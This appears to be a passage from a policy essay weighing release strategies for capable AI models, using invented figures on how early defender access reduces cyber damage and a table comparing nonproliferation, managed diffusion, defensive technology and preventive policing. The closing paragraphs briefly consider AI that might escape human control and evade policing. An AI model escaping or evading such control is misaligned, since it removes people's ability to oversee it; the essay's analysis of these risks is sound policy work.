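Delaying a model's public release reduces the total damage only to the extent that defenders with early access make repairs before the release. Suppose, using invented figures, that a public release would at first cause $2 billion of extra damage a month, and that repairs would halve the monthly damage every six months. The total would be about $17.3 billion. If defenders have the model to themselves for the first five months and make repairs at the same speed, the total falls to $9.7 billion. If the few who have access make repairs only a fifth as fast,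 it falls to $15.4 billion. If they repair nothing, the delay postpones the damage without reducing it.

By that standard, the delay was probably worthwhile for companies such as Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws in its own product. Open-source software benefited much less, because by early November maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. *the dual use gap* asks who benefits from defensive AI. Local governments, small organisations and volunteers may lack the tools or staff to use it, even if it improves faster than offensive AI.

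Defenders were hindered too, as when Hugging Face had to turn to an open-weight model to investigate its break-in. In The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong*, Andrew Ng treats this as clear evidence that open models make defence easier. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues more generally that open models give defenders access to the same class of tools as attackers. The case is good evidence that defenders need a model that will help them. Vetted access could also meet that need, but only if defenders can get it before an emergency.

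On balance, the repairs that did take place seem well worth a few months' delay for one model. Anthropic could have got more from the delay by admitting infrastructure operators from the start and paying for more of the repair work. The evidence for the government's June suspension is weaker, because it is unclear whether anyone used those weeks to make repairs they couldn't have made with the available models.

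### When each strategy is the better choice

| Strategy | Capable actors | Time before wide spread | Strength of defence | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Few, and all need something scarce | Long, or easy to extend | Weak for now | May be unrecoverable |
| Managed diffusion | Few at first, many later | Months or a few years | Improves quickly with early access | Costly but recoverable |
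| Defensive technology without restrictions | Already many | Little or none | Strong, or improving without early access | Recoverable |
| Preventive policing | Many | Little or none | Weak and unlikely to improve | Unrecoverable |

Managed diffusion mostly suits hacking capabilities. A few companies reach each new level first, software makers can use those companies' models to repair flaws, and society can recover from most attacks. Once an equivalent open-weight model is public, restricting the older closed model mainly inconveniences defenders, and effort should shift to repairs and to the next model. Old industrial equipment is an exception, and needs protection that doesn't depend on a delay before others catch up.

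For engineered pathogens, defence is slower and one failure could kill millions, so delaying the spread of the capability for longer justifies greater sacrifices. Nonproliferation is most likely to work for DNA and laboratory materials, which stay scarce even if capable AI becomes widespread. If training a capable biology model becomes cheap, controls on the model will fail, but suppliers can still refuse to make a pathogen's DNA.

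The case for containment is strongest for AI that might escape human control, provided only a few developers can build it. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models' lead of roughly six months would give people time to prepare for dangerous open ones. That argument requires the closed models to be under control, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. If even frontier systems take little computing power to train, there may be no identifiable first developer to restrict and no period of early access. Bostrom's policing would then be the only strategy in the table designed for the situation. Governments would have to monitor what people do on ordinary computers with almost no errors, and a system more capable than the police might still evade them.

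One model can fall into several of these categories at once. A company that runs the model itself can treat each skill differently. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, answered ordinary programming questions but not questions about pathogens. Publishing the weights releases every skill the model has, so the decision to publish should depend on the most dangerous one.
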